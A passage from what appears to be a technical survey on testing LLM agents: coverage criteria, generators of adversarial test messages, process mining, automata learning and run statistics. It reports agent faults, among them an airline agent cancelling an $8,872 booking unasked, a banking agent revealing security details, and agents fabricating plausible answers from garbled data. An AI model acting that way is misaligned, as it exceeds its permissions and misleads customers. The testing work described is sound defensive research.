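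Real models usually cooperate, so it is more useful to ask how much cooperation a test needs. In *With a little help from your friends*, van den Bos and Stoelinga (2023) let the tester play a Joker, which chooses the system's move as well as the tester's own. They look for the strategy that reaches a given state with the fewest Jokers. A real tester can't choose the system's move, so the finished test gives the same inputs and works as planned only if the system makes the helpful move. If the system does something else, the test continues from the new state as long as it can still reach the goal.

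Every transition of the refund agent depends on the model, so each one requires a Joker, and the test that needs the fewest Jokers follows the shortest path. Reaching Confirmed takes three Jokers in a fully live run and none if a script supplies the first three calls.

Van den Bos and Stoelinga tried their tests on simulations of four systems, including the TCP network protocol and Dropbox's file storage. For each of 50 target states, they ran 10,000 of their own tests and 10,000 random tests. Their tests reached every target more often, and for most targets the random tests almost never succeeded. The simulated systems chose their moves at random, but a language model doesn't, so the size of the advantage may not carry over.

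When a test run departs from its intended path, testers usually count it as inconclusive or failed. Wang and colleagues instead repeat the test if it could still reach new states. On a 99-state model of a reactor safety system, running a standard suite once covered 36% of the states, while repeating diverted tests covered 97%. The comparison is biased toward repetition because a single pass usually leaves some of the test budget unused, but a random walk that used the whole budget covered only 31%.

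The random walk did better on a chat system with six clients, covering 61% of the states compared with 50% for the repeated tests. That system had so many possible moves that planned tests kept going off course and starting again. A live model also has many possible moves, so it makes sense to record every transition a diverted run takes, including unplanned ones. The number of repeats needed is a statistical question.

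It also helps to record whether a missing step is an input that the tester never tried or a call that the model never made. *Language-Based Protocol Testing* (Liggesmeyer, Zamudio Amaya and Zeller, 2025) describes a protocol with a grammar that tags each message with its sender, which would allow this distinction. The paper's test generator writes the tester's messages, reads the other party's, and counts both towards coverage. For the refund agent, customer messages and tool results would carry the tester's tag, and tool calls would carry the model's.

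### Forcing branches with tool results

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses both of the tester's levers in JourneyBench, a benchmark of 703 simulated customer-service conversations. Each of its three procedures, such as processing a loan application, is a graph of tasks with conditions on the transitions. A breadth-first search can list every path because these graphs, unlike the refund agent's machine, have no loops.

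For each path, the software works out tool results that satisfy the path's conditions. If a path requires a credit score of at least 720, the tool returns 721. This reliably selects the branch, but it never tests a score of exactly 720, where a mistake in the condition is most likely to show. A second language model, GPT-4o, plays the customer. Its instructions list the steps to trigger, in order, and the details it may give.

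The simulated customer can spoil a test by itself. In one conversation, the agent asked for a payment method that wasn't in the customer's instructions. The conversation should have stopped there, but the customer made up an answer and the order went through. In another, the customer left before the last step. A tester therefore needs to check that the customer followed its instructions before blaming the agent.

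JourneyBench's main metric, the User Journey Coverage Score, measures correct behaviour rather than coverage. A conversation scores zero if any tool call is missing, extra or out of order. Otherwise, its score is the share of arguments that are correct. For example, a refund agent that harmlessly opened the same order twice would score zero.

The scores show why a tester should also steer the model into situations where something goes wrong. Balaji and colleagues compared giving GPT-4o the whole procedure in a single prompt with using software to track the current step and give the model only the instructions and tools for that step.

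| Situation | Whole procedure in the prompt | Software tracks the step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer lacks a required detail | 0.309 | 0.530 |

Tests in which everything worked would have shown no difference between the two designs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models would probably score higher.

### Agents, tools and handoffs

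Kahani and Bagherzadeh measured coverage directly on live models. They studied workflows with several agents that can hand a conversation over to each other. From code written for OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, their software extracts a graph

G = (V_A, V_T, E_allow, E_restrict, E_del).

V_A is the set of agents and V_T is the set of tools. E_allow contains every agent-tool pair in which the agent may call the tool, and E_restrict contains every pair in which it may not. E_del contains every pair of agents in which the first may hand over to the second. Only agents that the entry agent can reach through handoffs count.

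After each run x, the software records which agents took part, which allowed calls they made, which restricted calls produced explicit evidence such as a rejection, and which handoffs happened. There is one coverage criterion for each record. Let A, T, R and D be the reachable agents, allowed pairs, restricted pairs and handoffs, and let ⋃ combine the records from all runs in the suite:

- Agent coverage: C₁ = |A ∩ ⋃ agents(x)| / |A|
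- Allowed-tool coverage: C₂ = |T ∩ ⋃ tools(x)| / |T|
- Restricted-tool coverage: C₃ = |R ∩ ⋃ restricted(x)| / |R|
- Delegation coverage: C₄ = |D ∩ ⋃ delegations(x)| / |D|

If a set is empty, its coverage is 1. Kahani and Bagherzadeh call each member of the four sets an obligation.

The running example is an airline's customer service. A triage agent, which has no tools, passes customers to an agent that answers common questions or to one that changes seats. Each of those two agents has one tool and can hand the customer back. The workflow therefore has 3 agents, 2 allowed agent-tool pairs, 4 restricted pairs and 4 handoffs, for a total of 13 obligations.

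### Five attempts per obligation

For each obligation, a language model writes a customer message that should make the agents produce the required evidence. The software sends the message to the live agents and scores it 1 if the evidence appears in the run's record and 0 otherwise. A message that names the tool or agent also scores 0, since a real customer wouldn't know those names. After a failure, the language model uses what happened to write another message, up to five attempts in total.

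In one workflow, the goal was to make a general assistant hand over to a Spanish-speaking one. The first three messages asked for help in Spanish in different ways, and each time the general assistant answered the customer itself. The fourth also gave it the option of connecting the customer to somebody who spoke Spanish, and it handed over. All four messages were plausible, so a reviewer couldn't have known which would work just by reading them.

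One test can cover both an agent and one of its tools, because calling the tool also shows that the conversation reached the agent. The software doesn't combine other kinds of obligation, such as a tool call and a handoff, because they need different kinds of message.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied the method to ten workflows with 49 reachable agents, 47 tools and 403 obligations. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the messages and also played the agents. The table shows for how many obligations the required evidence appeared within five attempts. In the last column, that evidence was an attempted restricted call.

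| Workflow | Agents | Allowed calls made | Handoffs made | Restricted calls attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oai_customer_service | 3 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| oai_message_filter | 3 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| social_media_agent_system | 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 |
| deep_research_clone | 3 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| ydmitry_deep_research | 4 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| oai_research_bot | 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 12 |
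| value_investment | 4 | 13 of 24 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 12 |
| autopitch | 7 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 36 |
| oai_financial_research | 7 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 7 of 42 |
| octagon_vc_agents | 12 | 11 of 12 | 9 of 11 | 6 of 132 |
| Total | 49 | 45 of 65 | 31 of 41 | 23 of 248 |

The totals are 69% of allowed calls, 76% of handoffs and 9% of restricted calls. The paper's abstract instead gives 54 of 75 allowed calls and 36 of 48 handoffs. The table's figures are more likely to be right, because together with the 49 agents they add up to the 403 obligations that the abstract also reports, while the abstract's figures would add up to 420.

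### Why the misses cluster

In the four workflows where every tool is at most one handoff from the entry agent, the agents made all seven allowed calls. Most misses were in workflows with longer routes or several similar specialists.

The model chooses whether to make each handoff on a route. If it made each of two handoffs 80% of the time, the conversation would reach the right agent in 64% of runs, and that agent would still have to call the tool. An earlier agent may also do the job itself, as the general assistant did with Spanish. If two specialists have overlapping jobs, the coordinator may reasonably choose the one that isn't on the route. The language model that wrote the messages didn't receive the route, and Kahani and Bagherzadeh suggest that providing it would help.

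Some misses don't reflect the model's choices. Of the 20 missed allowed calls, 11 were in value_investment. Many of those were calls to handoffs that the extraction software had listed as tools, which the test software couldn't call. Excluding that workflow, the agents made 32 of 41 allowed calls (78%).

A missed obligation can therefore mean that the message was poor, that the model tended to choose another route, or that the path doesn't work. A tester can't tell which from five failed attempts alone, but may be able to from the records of the runs. If a tester of the refund agent never saw `refund` followed by `look_up`, they would first check whether the simulated customer ever asked about a second order.

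### Restricted calls

A run tests a restriction only if an agent tries the restricted call. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's software therefore writes requests that fit an agent's normal work but are designed to lead it to call another agent's tool. A stub replaces the restricted tool, records any attempt to call it, and returns a refusal.

A high count is good for allowed calls and handoffs but bad for restricted calls, where each success for the tester is a mistake by the model. The 23 attempts mostly involved agents doing work that the workflow assigns to another agent, and each one gives the developer a specific weakness to fix. Four workflows had no counted attempts after up to five messages per restriction, but Kahani and Bagherzadeh say this does not guarantee safety.

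As coverage, though, 23 of 248 is poor, because no attempt tested whether the other 225 restrictions were enforced. A better-behaved model would lower the figure further. If a refund agent's model never proposed a forbidden call, live tests would cover none of the 17 refusals in the agent's table, however many of them passed. It is therefore better to cover the refusals with scripted replies and use live attempts to measure how often the model errs.

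The figure of 23 may also be slightly too low. In the customer-service workflow, one test tried to make the seat agent use the question-answering tool. The triage agent attempted the call instead, and that agent and tool are also one of the four restricted pairs. The table still shows 0 of 4 because each test counted toward only its own target. Under the formula for C₃, evidence can come from any test in the suite, so the result would be 1 of 4.

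Coverage also depends on how many obligations are counted. In all ten workflows, every agent-tool pair that isn't allowed counts as restricted. The largest workflow has 12 agents and 12 tools, and of the 144 possible pairs, 12 are allowed and 132 are restricted. Restrictions make up 62% of all obligations in the study, and many may cover calls that no agent would have a reason to make. A tester with limited time would do better to start with tools that can cause harm.

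### How far the results reach

Each evaluation ran only once, with one small model from 2025. Another run could give different counts, and a newer model could be better or worse at following a route. Kahani and Bagherzadeh present the results as evidence that the method is feasible. Most of the workflows are demonstrations or research projects, and all use the same library.

The tools were stubs, so the tests show which calls the agents attempted but not whether the real tools would have worked. In a separate experiment on the customer-service workflow, the stubs returned errors or garbled data. The tests for both tools still passed in each case, because the agents attempted the call, didn't crash and didn't show the customer the raw error. But when the data was garbled, the agent sometimes wrote a plausible answer anyway, which a check of the final answer might have caught.

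The experiments on all ten workflows took about eleven hours and 3,637 calls to the language model that wrote the messages. The largest workflow accounted for nearly half of the time. This pace is acceptable for an occasional test but slow for a suite that developers want to run after every change.

### What this graph leaves out about order

The tool edges record which agent may call which tool, but not when. Handoffs partly order the agents, since a conversation has to reach an agent before that agent can act, but full coverage still shows little about the order of tool calls. The refund system has one agent, five allowed tools and no handoffs, so it has only six obligations. The routine refund case covers all six, but so does a run that pays the refund before the customer agrees, as long as it calls `confirm` later.

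AgentOps, a platform for monitoring agents, publishes the code for the customer-service example in its documentation. In that code, the handoff to the seat agent sets a flight number, and `update_seat` stops with an error if there isn't one. The tool therefore works only after the handoff, but the graph can't represent this ordering rule. The tests replace the tool with a stub, so the check for a flight number presumably never runs.

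The five-attempt loop would also work with a policy machine. Each obligation would be a transition, such as `look_up` from Confirmed, and the software would accept a message only if the run took that transition. No published result shows how well models can be led through such a machine. Long routes would probably still be difficult, since the model makes another choice at each transition.

### Turning walks into tasks

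Huang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation*, generate tests from the order of calls. Their tool, StateGen, walks through a state machine and turns each walk into a written task. The model under test then writes a program that makes the calls, instead of choosing them one at a time in a conversation.

1. It starts with random data and lists the calls that are valid in the current state.
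2. For each valid call, it finds the earlier calls that last changed the data this call would use. Each of them forms a pair with the new call.
3. It prefers a call that creates a new pair. If there is none, it chooses at random and favours calls whose pairs have been rare so far.
4. It updates the state and repeats these steps until the walk has five calls. It may also add an if-else branch.
5. One language model describes the resulting program in plain language. Another checks that the description is natural and precise enough to reproduce the program.
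6. StateGen runs the original program and saves the results, which serve as the oracle.

Each pair in the second step consists of two calls that share data. Unlike the calls in a transition pair, they don't have to be consecutive. In the refund agent, `refund` relies on the agreement that `confirm` recorded, so the two would form a pair even if another call came between them.

To compare StateGen with other generators, Huang and colleagues used a simpler measure, adjacent transition coverage. It divides the number of different pairs of consecutive calls by M², where M is the number of available calls. M² includes every pair, whether or not it is possible. The refund agent's five tools make 25 pairs, but its policy permits only nine, so a suite of permitted sequences can score at most 36%. The measure also doesn't distinguish between states, so the machine's 15 transition pairs are counted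 as only nine.

StateGen generated programs for three applications with five or six calls each: a service that stores user sessions, the PyTorch library for neural networks, and a set of speech tools. It covered more pairs, and did so faster, than a version without the guidance in the third step. Programs that GPT-4.1 wrote directly from the documentation covered far fewer pairs, and many needed repairs before they would run. This agrees with the results of Sanli and colleagues on language models as generators.

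The finished benchmark has 120 tasks. Three of the researchers read 180 candidates, rejected 27 for problems such as ambiguous descriptions, and drew 40 for each application from the rest. GPT-4.1 solved 56% of the tasks on the first attempt and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 45%. GPT-4.1-nano and Llama 4 Scout each solved about a third, and Qwen2.5-Coder a quarter. All five models are now old. GPT-4.1 solved 78% of the PyTorch tasks but less than half that share of the session tasks, possibly because its training data contained far more PyTorch code.

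On the speech tools, 52% to 83% of failures, depending on the model, were programs that ran to the end but produced the wrong result. A test that checked only for crashes would have passed them.

These scores also show a problem with measuring coverage on the tasks. StateGen measures coverage on the programs it used to generate the tasks. A model that solves 56% of the tasks may never make some of the intended calls, so even if the programs cover every pair, the live runs may cover fewer. Kahani and Bagherzadeh avoid this problem by counting only what happened in a run.

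StateGen's tasks also give the model much more direction than a customer would. They describe the required steps closely enough for the model to reproduce the program, whereas a customer who wants a refund doesn't explain that the agent should verify their identity first. A high score on such tasks shows that a model can make calls in an order it has been given, but not that it will find the permitted order in its policy and keep to it.

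Someone also has to model each application's documentation by hand before StateGen can walk through it, whereas Lin and colleagues build their graph from recorded conversations.

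## Testing a state machine recovered from conversations

A company that buys its support agent from a supplier may have access only to the chat window, with no policy machine, no code from which to extract a workflow graph, and no log of tool calls. Lin and colleagues built AgentEval for this situation. It tests an agent only by starting fresh conversations, sending messages and reading the replies. It recovers a graph of the agent's behaviour from these conversations, then uses the graph to decide where to test.

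### From conversations to a graph

AgentEval explores most agents in 12 conversations, each with at most six customer messages. In one, the customer asks what the agent can do. Two carry an ordinary request through to the end, and one repeats an earlier request to check that the agent handles it the same way. Before each of the other eight, a language model reads the conversations so far and picks a behaviour that they have barely explored.

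A language model then reads all the conversations, lists activities, such as "request confirmation", and labels each of the agent's replies with one activity. Replies that ask for a booking number in different words get the same label. The customer's messages get labels too.

AgentEval then builds a directly-follows graph, a standard tool in process mining, which reconstructs business processes from event logs. The graph has one node for each activity, and an arrow from one activity to another if the second ever immediately followed the first. The formal definition in *Revisiting the Alpha Algorithm To Enable Real-Life Process Discovery Applications* (2023) also includes how often each arrow occurred and an artificial start and end. AgentEval labels each arrow with the customer messages that led along it. Its graph of an airline agent had 46 activities and 54 transitions.

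Unlike in the refund agent's policy machine, the inputs in this graph are the customer's messages, and the agent's own activities are the nodes.

### Different behaviour, same graph

A directly-follows graph keeps only adjacent pairs of activities, so it can hide a broken rule. Suppose that the refund agent again has the always-permitted `search_help` tool, and that it mentions every call in its replies, so that its activities match its tools. Two versions of the agent, P and Q, each serve two customers:

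| Version | One customer | Another customer |
|---|---|---|
| P | `verify`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `search_help`, `refund`, `close` | `verify`, `look_up`, `search_help`, `close` |
| Q | `verify`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `search_help`, `close` | `verify`, `look_up`, `search_help`, `refund`, `close` |

P follows the policy. Q pays a customer who never agreed to a refund, and closes another customer's case without paying even though that customer did agree. Yet the two graphs are identical, including the count on every arrow. *Resolution limits for process comparison from event data* (2026) works out in general which differences between processes a table of adjacent pairs can't show.

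Other methods can distinguish such histories. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model to label an agent's steps, but then arranges the recorded runs in a tree and merges two points if similar behaviour follows them, so the same label can belong to several states. Given enough runs, this method could separate a `search_help` after `confirm` from one straight after `look_up`, because different calls follow. Lin and colleagues preferred the directly-follows graph because the same labels always produce the same graph, and its nodes are easy to list and target.

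### A test at every node

AgentEval cycles through the nodes and uses a language model to write tests that disturb the conversation near each one. The customer might ask for an action before its prerequisite, give an incomplete value, or carry on after the conversation should have ended. If the disturbance needs earlier turns, the test replays them first. For the refund agent, a test near "pay refund" might have the customer agree to a refund on order A, then ask for the money for order B. A separate language model judges the run as pass, fail or inconclusive from the conversation alone.

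Lin and colleagues tried this on the airline, retail, telecom and banking agents of τ³-bench, the successor to τ²-bench. The agents ran on DeepSeek-v4-flash. In each of five repetitions, AgentEval wrote up to 50 such tests per agent. Another language model, the auditor, scored the tests by reading the agent's code, policy, database and tool calls, none of which AgentEval sees.

The auditor grouped the tests by boundary, a point where a correct agent must check something before it proceeds. The average number of distinct boundaries covered ranged from 38.8 (telecom) to 46.0 (airline). Coverage can't be given as a percentage because nobody has a list of all the boundaries. The false-alarm rate, the share of correct runs that the judge failed, was between 0.03 and 0.07.

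That rate is probably too low. The judge and the auditor both found a fault in 81 runs, but the researchers confirmed only 43 of these by hand. The published rate relies on the auditor's labels, so it doesn't count the other 38 as false alarms. Including them would roughly double it. By the same rough calculation, about one in three failed boundary tests would show a real fault.

Some of the real faults were serious. In one test, a customer asked the airline agent to cancel a business-class trip for two, gave a reason, and withdrew the request in the next message. The agent had already cancelled the $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation. In another test, a customer activating a replacement debit card gave the wrong security details, and the banking agent told the customer the correct ones.

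### What the node targets contribute

Lin and colleagues tested whether the graph helps by comparing AgentEval with three simpler ways of writing boundary tests from the same kind of exploration. The first gave the language model only the recorded conversations. The second also picked a random turn for each test to disturb. The third included a written summary of the graph but didn't assign tests to nodes. The table gives the average number of distinct boundaries.

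| Agent | Conversations only | Random turn | Graph summary | A target at each node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 36.4 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| Retail | 36.2 | 31.6 | 35.6 | 42.6 |
| Telecom | 38.2 | 28.0 | 36.8 | 38.8 |
| Banking | 39.0 | 36.2 | 37.4 | 42.4 |

Node targets gave the highest average for every agent, but the standard deviations are between 3 and 7 boundaries, so the small advantage for telecom could easily be chance. The summary alone helped only with the airline agent, so the benefit seems to come from making the generator visit every node.

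Covering more boundaries didn't clearly reveal more faults. Over the five repetitions, the hand check confirmed 43 faulty runs with node targets, 39 with random turns, 32 with conversations only and 21 with the summary. Random turns covered the fewest boundaries but produced nearly as many confirmed faulty runs as node targets.

Because the original agents had few faults, Lin and colleagues also planted some. They edited one reply in each of 89 recorded conversations, for example to make the agent skip a confirmation, and the judge caught an average of 74.3 of these edits. They then altered the agents themselves, and AgentEval's tests caught 28.0 of 32 changes to the policy text and 17.0 of 29 changes to the tools.

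Faulty tools were hardest to catch in the retail agent, where 3.4 of 8 were caught. The agent often inferred the right value from the conversation and ignored the tool's wrong one, or noticed the error and passed the customer to a person. A judge that reads only the conversation also can't detect a tool that silently refunds the wrong amount.

### Replacing nodes with statements

Several of the same researchers criticised their own graph in *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, October 2026). One node merges all replies of the same kind, and one arrow merges all the messages that led from one activity to the next, so either can hide several policy conditions. For instance, the refund agent's "pay refund" node involves the conditions that the customer has agreed and that the agreement is for this order. The graph also doesn't specify the right behaviour, so the language model that writes the test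 has to guess both the condition and the expected reply.

AdaT² instead extracts statements from the agent's replies, each describing one condition and what the agent should do when that condition holds. For example, after the airline agent explains why it can't change the cabin on only one flight, AdaT² can record that all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class. It stores the reply as evidence, and a language model discards statements that the evidence doesn't support.

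A plain test checks one statement. A transformed test combines a statement with one of 91 instructions, such as leaving out a required detail or approving only part of a change. This can change whether the customer's request meets the condition, and therefore how the agent should behave.

With 126 statements there would be 11,466 combinations, so AdaT² selects among them. It gives priority to statements unlike those it has already used and to instructions that have produced usable tests. For the airline agent, it needed about 52 attempts to write 50 tests, compared with 75 using random selection. It also gives priority to instructions whose tests the agent passed, because a failure often means the test is bad. But this also lowers the scores of instructions that expose real faults.

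For comparison, the researchers re-implemented AgentEval without its limit of 50 tests, so that it could write a test for every node and arrow. Each table cell gives the AdaT² result first. In a rule-based test, all the expected behaviour follows from the agent's prompt, tool code or knowledge base. A boundary has two sides, one where its condition holds and one where it doesn't.

| Agent | Tests | Rule-based tests | Boundaries covered | Sides covered |
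|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 300 / 90 | 83% / 56% | 75 / 71 | 88 / 78 |
| Banking | 300 / 91 | 82% / 68% | 147 / 82 | 158 / 101 |
| Retail | 276 / 83 | 77% / 66% | 71 / 70 | 86 / 77 |
| Telecom | 300 / 86 | 63% / 48% | 77 / 64 | 84 / 65 |

AdaT²'s clearest gain over AgentEval is in the second column of figures, which shows the share of tests that checked for behaviour that seems sensible but that the agent's own rules don't define, such as asking for a missing value. This share was between 3% and 12% for AdaT², compared with between 22% and 36% for AgentEval.

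The gain in boundary coverage is harder to attribute to the statements, because AdaT² had more than three times as many tests. With the same number of tests, a simpler generator that wrote tests directly from the conversations covered at least as many boundaries as AdaT²'s plain tests. However, the simpler generator stopped after 83 to 126 tests because it found no more that the conversations supported. Statements may therefore be most useful as a steady source of new targets for tests.

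AdaT² also caught more planted faults than AgentEval. The researchers planted eight faults in each of two agents by rewriting policy passages. AdaT²'s tests caught all eight in the airline agent and four in the retail agent, while AgentEval's caught five and two. On the unaltered agents, an expert confirmed faults in 12 runs of AdaT²'s tests and six of AgentEval's, though AdaT²'s rate per test was lower.

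Each tool covered both sides of fewer than a quarter of the boundaries it reached. This is a serious weakness, because a refund agent that refused everyone would pass every test on the side where it should refuse.

### Coverage of what exploration found

A recovered graph contains only what happened during exploration, so full coverage of it can be misleading. Suppose exploration of the refund agent produces only two action sequences, the routine case and the sequence `verify`, `look_up`, `close`. Every tool appears, so the recovered graph has all the nodes. It has six arrows, and two tests that repeat those conversations cover them all. But the complete tool graph has ten. One of the four missing arrows, from `confirm` back to `look_up`, is where the agent's carried-over confirmation would begin.

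More exploration can lower measured coverage. If a third conversation reveals the order switch, the same two tests cover only six of seven arrows.

Lin and colleagues give some indication of how much exploration misses. They listed 145 documented behaviours of the four agents by hand and checked how many were covered by AgentEval's other tests, which replay ordinary workflows from exploration. Average coverage was 95% for the airline and retail agents, 87% for telecom and 72% for banking. Exploration of the banking agent was longer, with 16 conversations of up to ten messages, but that agent has more services to find. A suite could visit every node of the banking graph and still miss a substantial part of what the agent does.

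The results on planted faults don't measure this gap. Lin and colleagues based each change to an agent on a rule or tool that an existing test already used, and ran only the related tests. The sample therefore couldn't include faults in unexplored services.

A tester without the documentation can try to estimate what is missing, using a method that ecologists developed for counting species. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) applies it to event logs. If the tester has seen S different arrows, of which f₁ occurred exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the Chao1 estimate of the total is

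S + f₁² / (2f₂).

If eight arrows have been seen, two of them once and one of them twice, the estimate is 8 + 4/2 = 10, so the graph is about 80% complete. The estimate assumes that every real arrow would eventually turn up again, so an agent's one-off odd replies make the graph look less complete than it is. A small sample can make it look more complete, because the formula gives 100% if no arrow happens to occur exactly once. AgentEval also steers its conversations towards rarely seen behaviour, so they aren't the random sample that such estimates need.

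### Learning a machine by experiment

Automata learning offers a stronger guarantee for systems that meet its assumptions. The learner chooses its own experiments and uses the results to work out how many states the system has. The best-known algorithm is L\*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes two kinds of query that the learner uses. A membership query tests how the system responds to one sequence. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine is correct and returns a counterexample if it isn't.

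Suppose a tester can submit calls to the refund agent's enforcer but has never seen its table. The version of L\* for machines with outputs has the following steps.

1. Reset the enforcer and try each of the five actions. It allows only `verify`. This pattern of answers identifies the starting state.
2. Perform one action, then try all five again, with a reset before each attempt. After `verify`, the enforcer allows `look_up` and `close`. This is a new pattern, so it must be a new state.
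3. Repeat from each new state until no action leads to a new pattern.
4. Draw the resulting machine and ask an equivalence query. If there is a counterexample, use it to split a state, and continue.

The learner uses 130 short sequences to find the five states of a correct enforcer. If the enforcer has the carry-over fault, the learner finds a sixth pattern after `verify`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `look_up`, and uses 155 sequences in total. The tester can then see in the learned machine that a refund is possible without a current agreement.

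If the confirmation began to carry over only at the second `look_up` after it, the same 130 sequences would produce the same answers as a correct enforcer. Only the equivalence query could reveal the mistake, with the counterexample `verify`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `look_up`, `look_up`, `refund`. Angluin's algorithm takes time polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample, but it relies on equivalence queries, which nobody can answer for a real system.

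Random sampling is one substitute. Angluin shows that for the i-th equivalence query, it is enough to draw

(1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

random sequences and compare the answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final machine then disagrees with the system on less than a share ε of sequences drawn in the same way. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the first query takes 369 sequences. But if customers rarely switch orders after agreeing, that case could be entirely within the remaining 1%.

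### Black-box checking

Conformance testing is another substitute for the equivalence query. To check a single rule, such as "no refund without a current confirmation", *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) combines conformance testing with learning. After each round of learning, software searches the proposed machine for a sequence that breaks the rule.

If the proposed machine allows a sequence that breaks the rule, the tester tries that sequence on the real system. Either the system also breaks the rule, or the tester uses the sequence to correct the machine. If the proposed machine obeys the rule, the tester compares it with the system using the W-method, assuming first that the system has no more states than the machine, then one more, and so on up to a chosen bound.

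Black-box checking often finds faults early. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, tested it on simulations built from 77 models of real network software and controllers. When the full machine could be learned, black-box checking found violations with 3.4% of the queries needed when learning the whole machine before checking it.

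Proving that there is no fault takes much more testing. Peled and colleagues illustrate this with a machine like a combination lock, which misbehaves only after one exact sequence and returns to the start after any wrong step. With p actions and at most n states, ruling out every such lock takes on the order of pⁿ⁻¹ steps. For five actions and ten states, that is about two million steps.

Even when the maximum number of states is unknown, passing a check of a rule like the refund one means that either the system obeys the rule, or both the system and the shortest sequence that breaks the rule are larger than some size. That size grows with the time spent testing. A directly-follows graph gives no such bound. However, *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) notes that the learned machine is certain to match the system only on the sequences the tester tried.

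A conversational agent breaks most of the assumptions behind this result, as it does with the W-method. Its inputs are free text, whereas Peled and colleagues require a known, finite set. The tester could choose a few standard messages, but the result would then apply only to those. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) extends learning to infinitely many inputs by grouping them with logical conditions, an approach that would suit refund amounts better than free text.

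The agent isn't deterministic either. L\* treats any difference in the answers as evidence of another state, so if the agent asked for agreement in one run but not the next, the learner could keep adding states that don't exist. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023) replaces the deterministic machine with a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to the next state with some probability, so a single experiment can't establish any answer.

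Finally, the tester must be able to see whether the system accepted each input. An agent's reply may omit the tools it called or describe a refund that never happened. Lin and colleagues rejected active automata learning for AgentEval because a conversational agent doesn't answer the queries that this method needs, but an enforcer does. If the supplier lets the customer submit tool calls directly to the enforcer, the customer can learn its state machine and have the person responsible for refunds read it.

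## How many runs are needed when the agent's choices vary

The enforcer is deterministic, so each of its tests needs only one run. But when a customer switches orders, a live model may open order B in one run and refund order A in the next. A single visit to a transition shows that the agent can take it, but gives almost no idea how often it will.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much identical runs differ. The study ran three coding models in two agent programs on 500 programming tasks, ten times per setting, totaling 60,000 runs. Depending on the setting, the highest and lowest success rates among the ten repetitions were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Runs still varied at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most likely next word, because rounding and the grouping of requests on the server still differ. Runs often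 diverged within the first few percent of their text.

### Reaching a transition and acting correctly there

For `look_up` from Confirmed, a tester needs to know how often a run reaches that step and how often the agent then acts correctly by obtaining a new agreement before it pays.

If a run takes a transition with probability p, then n independent runs take it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

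The table gives the number of runs that raises this to 95%.

| Chance per run (p) | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.02 | 149 |
| 0.01 | 299 |

The probability p that a run completes the intended route falls quickly as the route gets longer. Suppose the route is `verify`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `look_up`, `confirm`, `refund`, and the model makes each call as intended 90% of the time. A run then completes the route with probability 0.9⁶ = 53%. With four runs, there is a 95% chance that at least one completes it, but only an 8% chance that all four do. One success is enough to cover the route, so coverage doesn't show that the agent will succeed every time, as a customer needs it to.

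Benchmarks report pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed). One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. If every task had had a 34.4% chance of being solved on each attempt, the last two figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. They differ because the agent could reliably solve some tasks and hardly ever solve others.

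The same can happen with customer messages. A transition may have an average p of 2% because a few messages usually lead to it and the rest never do. Running one of those other messages 149 times would never produce the transition, so it is better to spread the runs over different messages. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found a similar limit on coding problems. Repeating the same problems narrowed the confidence intervals by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model, because repetition can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of problems.

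To see how often the agent acts wrongly, the tester counts violations. If n runs contain none, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. No violation in 300 runs limits the rate to about 1%. No violation in five runs limits it only to 45%.

An upper limit on the violation rate per run can hide a high error rate at a rare transition. If customers switch orders in 2% of runs and the agent mishandles half of those cases, the violation rate is only 1% per run. In 300 runs the tester would see about six switches, and even if the agent handled all six correctly, its error rate at the switch could plausibly be as high as 39%. To bound that error rate at 1%, the tester needs 299 correct responses, which takes about 15,000 full conversations. Scripting the opening, as Kohl and colleagues do, reduces this to 299 runs, but the result applies only to conversations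 that begin the way the script does.

Such large numbers are necessary only for errors that the enforcer can't block, such as calling `confirm` without asking the customer.

### When runs aren't independent

These formulas assume that every run has the same chance of success and that no run affects another. Adaptive retries break these assumptions. In Kahani and Bagherzadeh's five-attempt loop, each new message depends on how the previous one failed, so five misses don't justify the 45% limit.

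*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) lists other threats. A provider may store its reply to a request and reuse it for identical requests. In the extreme case, all 149 runs are copies of a single run. A provider may also update the model partway through testing. If an update comes halfway through 300 clean runs, only 150 of them test the current model, and the limit on its violation rate rises to 2%. Recording the time and model version of each run helps the tester notice an update.

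Bhardwaj recommends shuffling the order of runs, finishing them within a short period, and varying the temperature and random seed to avoid stored replies. But if the temperature varies, the result averages over settings that real customers may never encounter.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

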